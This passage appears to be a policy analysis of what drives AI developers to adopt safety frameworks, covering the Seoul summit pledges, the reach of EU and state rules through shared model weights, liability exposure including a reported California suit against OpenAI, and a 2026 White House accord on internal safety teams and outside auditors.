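Voluntary pledges made in public with a deadline have led companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit. Meta refused to sign the EU Code a few months later, so the Code was not its reason for having a framework. Pledges are less effective at ensuring quality, since xAI met the deadline with a draft.

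The tests apply to users everywhere because those users share the same underlying model. A developer that tests the example model for systemic risk in order to sell it in Europe has tested the same weights that Californians use, even though California's law does not cover the model. Protecting the Californian users costs almost nothing extra. This explanation covers only work done on the weights, such as training, evaluation and security, and not incident reports.

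The effect of liability is harder to assess. Neither state law gives injured people a new right to sue, but ordinary law applies to a model whatever its class. A company that knows a model is dangerous in one country will struggle to defend weaker safeguards in another, which encourages it to use the same safeguards in both. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came long after the frameworks, so it did not cause them. It could matter more than the AI Act for tests inside laboratories, because the court would not need to decide whether anyone had placed the model on the market.

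The White House accord of September 2026 will show whether a pledge can get developers to do more than the law requires. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, and the group includes both of the large American developers that refused all or part of the EU Code. But the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may have little except a company's own framework to check it against.
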